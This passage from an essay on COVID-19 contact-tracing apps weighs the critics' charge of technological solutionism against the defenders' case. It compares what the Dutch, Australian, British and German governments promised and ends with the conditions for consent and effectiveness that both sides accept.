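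Both judgements seem right. The companies' rules prevented the kind of misuse that later came to light in Singapore, but they also took a decision away from parliaments. A legislature could have required Apple to open its phones to a national app, though few legislatures would have wanted that fight in April 2020. Siffels and Sharon add that Apple and Google had this power only because governments had already decided they needed an app.

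Jane Bambauer and Brian Ray argue in *COVID-19 Apps Are Terrible* that putting privacy above everything else produced a tool that rarely gave its users any information. An app that shared more data with health officials would have been more useful to tracers. But it might also have had fewer users, and Norway's regulator stopped an app of that kind.

### The defenders' case

In guidance from the spring of 2020, the World Health Organization and European health authorities described apps as an addition to human tracing. Some of the people who built the apps described them the same way. The European researchers who designed the DP-3T protocol wrote that it would "help slow" the spread of the virus by making it faster and simpler to notify people. Jason Bay, who led the development of Singapore's TraceTogether, said he had never intended it to replace manual tracing and that a human should always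 be involved.

The case for contact-tracing apps is partly that they are fast and can reach strangers. They can also warn people the patient does not want to name to an official, such as a lover, a colleague without a work permit or a guest at an illegal party.

According to *People Count* (2021), Landau's book on contact-tracing apps, human tracing succeeds only if governments earn the public's trust by keeping information confidential and working with communities. Where governments have not earned that trust, an anonymous warning from an app may be the only one a contact gets.

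Because decentralised apps keep users anonymous, they can do little of what a human tracer can, such as asking whether there was a wall between two people, explaining the rules in another language or arranging a test. The person warned may have nobody to answer their questions.

Blay, who had a personal stake in the DP-3T project, thought Morozov's critique was out of date. Scientists and civil society groups had developed many of the European apps, and had written in their own papers that an app would not solve the crisis. Blay also did not accept that a warning is a nudge, since it openly tells people about a risk and lets them decide what to do.

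This is a good defence of the engineers, but they did not decide whether to build more laboratories or hire more tracers. In another post, *Technical interventions as discursive devices* (2020), Blay similarly argues that solutionism now often comes from the public sector rather than the technology industry.

### Adding to tracing and complementing it

Defenders of the apps often called them a "complement" to human tracing, meaning that a country should have both. Strictly speaking, an app complements testing and isolation but partly substitutes for human tracers.

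Suppose an app reaches 8% of contacts and tracers reach 40%, independently of each other. The app then adds 8% of the remaining 60%, or about five contacts in every hundred. If tracers reach 90%, it adds fewer than one.

The calculation leaves out the value of warning people earlier and of reaching strangers whom tracers would always miss. Even so, it explains why an overstretched health service had the most to gain from an app, and why critics were suspicious, since a government that has neglected its tracers can make the strongest case for buying one.

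### What officials promised

The critics' charge is partly about what governments told the public, which can be checked. In April 2020, Dutch officials said that an app with 60% adoption could replace some of the tracers' work. The government dropped this explicit claim of partial substitution within weeks.

Australia's prime minister, Scott Morrison, promoted the COVIDSafe app as a substitute for restrictions rather than for human tracers. He said that the country needed it to "open up the economy", and compared using it to putting on sunscreen before going out. The app's data went to state health officials, who phoned the contacts themselves. Australia did relax its restrictions that May, but it had very few cases and the app had found almost nobody.

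Sean McDonald, a specialist in digital governance, had worried about promises like Morrison's. In Brookings' *Contact-tracing apps are political*, he argues that the apps' most political aspect was their likely role in reopening societies, since they could give false hope and make a premature reopening look legitimate. He notes that South Korea and Singapore used technology in addition to human tracers and still had not contained the virus.

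Britain's app began as a substitute for public health work and became an aid to it. The government stopped routine contact tracing in March 2020 and did not restart it on a large scale until late May, but its health service was developing an app throughout that time. The version it tried on the Isle of Wight sent warnings when users reported symptoms, so for a while the app replaced tests as well as tracers. By June the head of Test and Trace, Dido Harding, was calling the app the cherry on the cake and not the cake. When the national app came out in September, Hancock presented it as one of several measures, saying that the country had to use "every tool at our disposal". By then the app sent warnings based on test results, and England had thousands of human tracers.

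German officials were the most careful of the four, describing their app as one part of a wider system. At the launch in June 2020, the health minister, Jens Spahn, said that it was not a cure-all. However, many laboratories could not yet send results to the app electronically, so some users had to phone a hotline for a code before they could warn others.

On this record, critics were right that some governments meant apps to replace something, whether tracers' time, the wait for a test, or restrictions on meeting people. But critics were wrong when they said that apps were supposed to end the pandemic on their own. An article in about:intel, for instance, says that Europe had agreed to present apps as a way to overcome "all the problems" of the pandemic, but none of these four governments claimed that. Few of the people who proposed an app fit Taylor's definition of solutionism either, which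 is the belief that technology *alone* can solve a complex problem.

Defenders of the apps sometimes rely on the same exaggeration, rebutting the claim that people expected an app to end the pandemic. This does not answer the charge that a government started with an app and neglected its contact tracers.

### Conditions that both sides accept

The two sides disagree about apps but want many of the same things from them. Taylor concludes that technology "must support rather than lead", a view close to Bay's. Lyle Ungar, a computer scientist who called apps at best a minor supplement, proposed in an article for Knowledge at Wharton that countries borrow from call centres, where software helps human callers. Under his proposal, phones would help people share information accurately with tracers.

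There is also broad agreement that contact-tracing apps need users' consent. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Lessons from the App Store* (2023) points out that such technologies work only if people agree to share their data, and that governments had an interest in persuading the public that they were useful and safe. That interest is a reason for someone other than the government to judge whether an app works. The Netherlands protected consent in October 2020 with a temporary law that made it an offence to force anyone to use CoronaMelder, so an employer or a restaurant could not demand to see it.

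Landau says in *Designing Better Contact-Tracing Apps for the Next Pandemic* (Tufts Now, 2021) that an app should be effective, protect privacy and make health care fairer. Few defenders would object to any of these aims, but the aims can conflict. Bambauer and Ray would accept less privacy for a more effective app, while the DP-3T researchers would not.

CoronaMelder, the Dutch contact-tracing app, met most of the usual conditions for good design but was still open to the critics' main objection. The government published the app's code, protected its users' privacy and commissioned an ethical review. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, titled its 2020 article for the European network EDRi *How to create an excellent process to deliver a worthless contact-tracing app*. "Worthless" was premature because the app had not yet launched nationally, but testing and tracing were already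 in trouble. According to Siffels and Sharon, the ethics panel considered when a contact-tracing app is effective, but not whether an app was the right answer.

They think a government should settle that before any design work begins, while it can still choose to have no app. The Netherlands Scientific Council for Government Policy took a milder view. It told parliament that the wish to use an app was entirely understandable, but warned that hasty decisions could have long-term consequences that are harder to put right (WRR, 2020).

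A government can write down the purpose of a contact-tracing app, and the result that would count as failure, in days. The advisory committee to Hugo de Jonge, the Dutch health minister, asked him for both in May 2020, more than four months before the launch. Defenders can fairly say that a government that waits for proof will get its app after the wave has passed, but the committee's request did not require waiting for proof.
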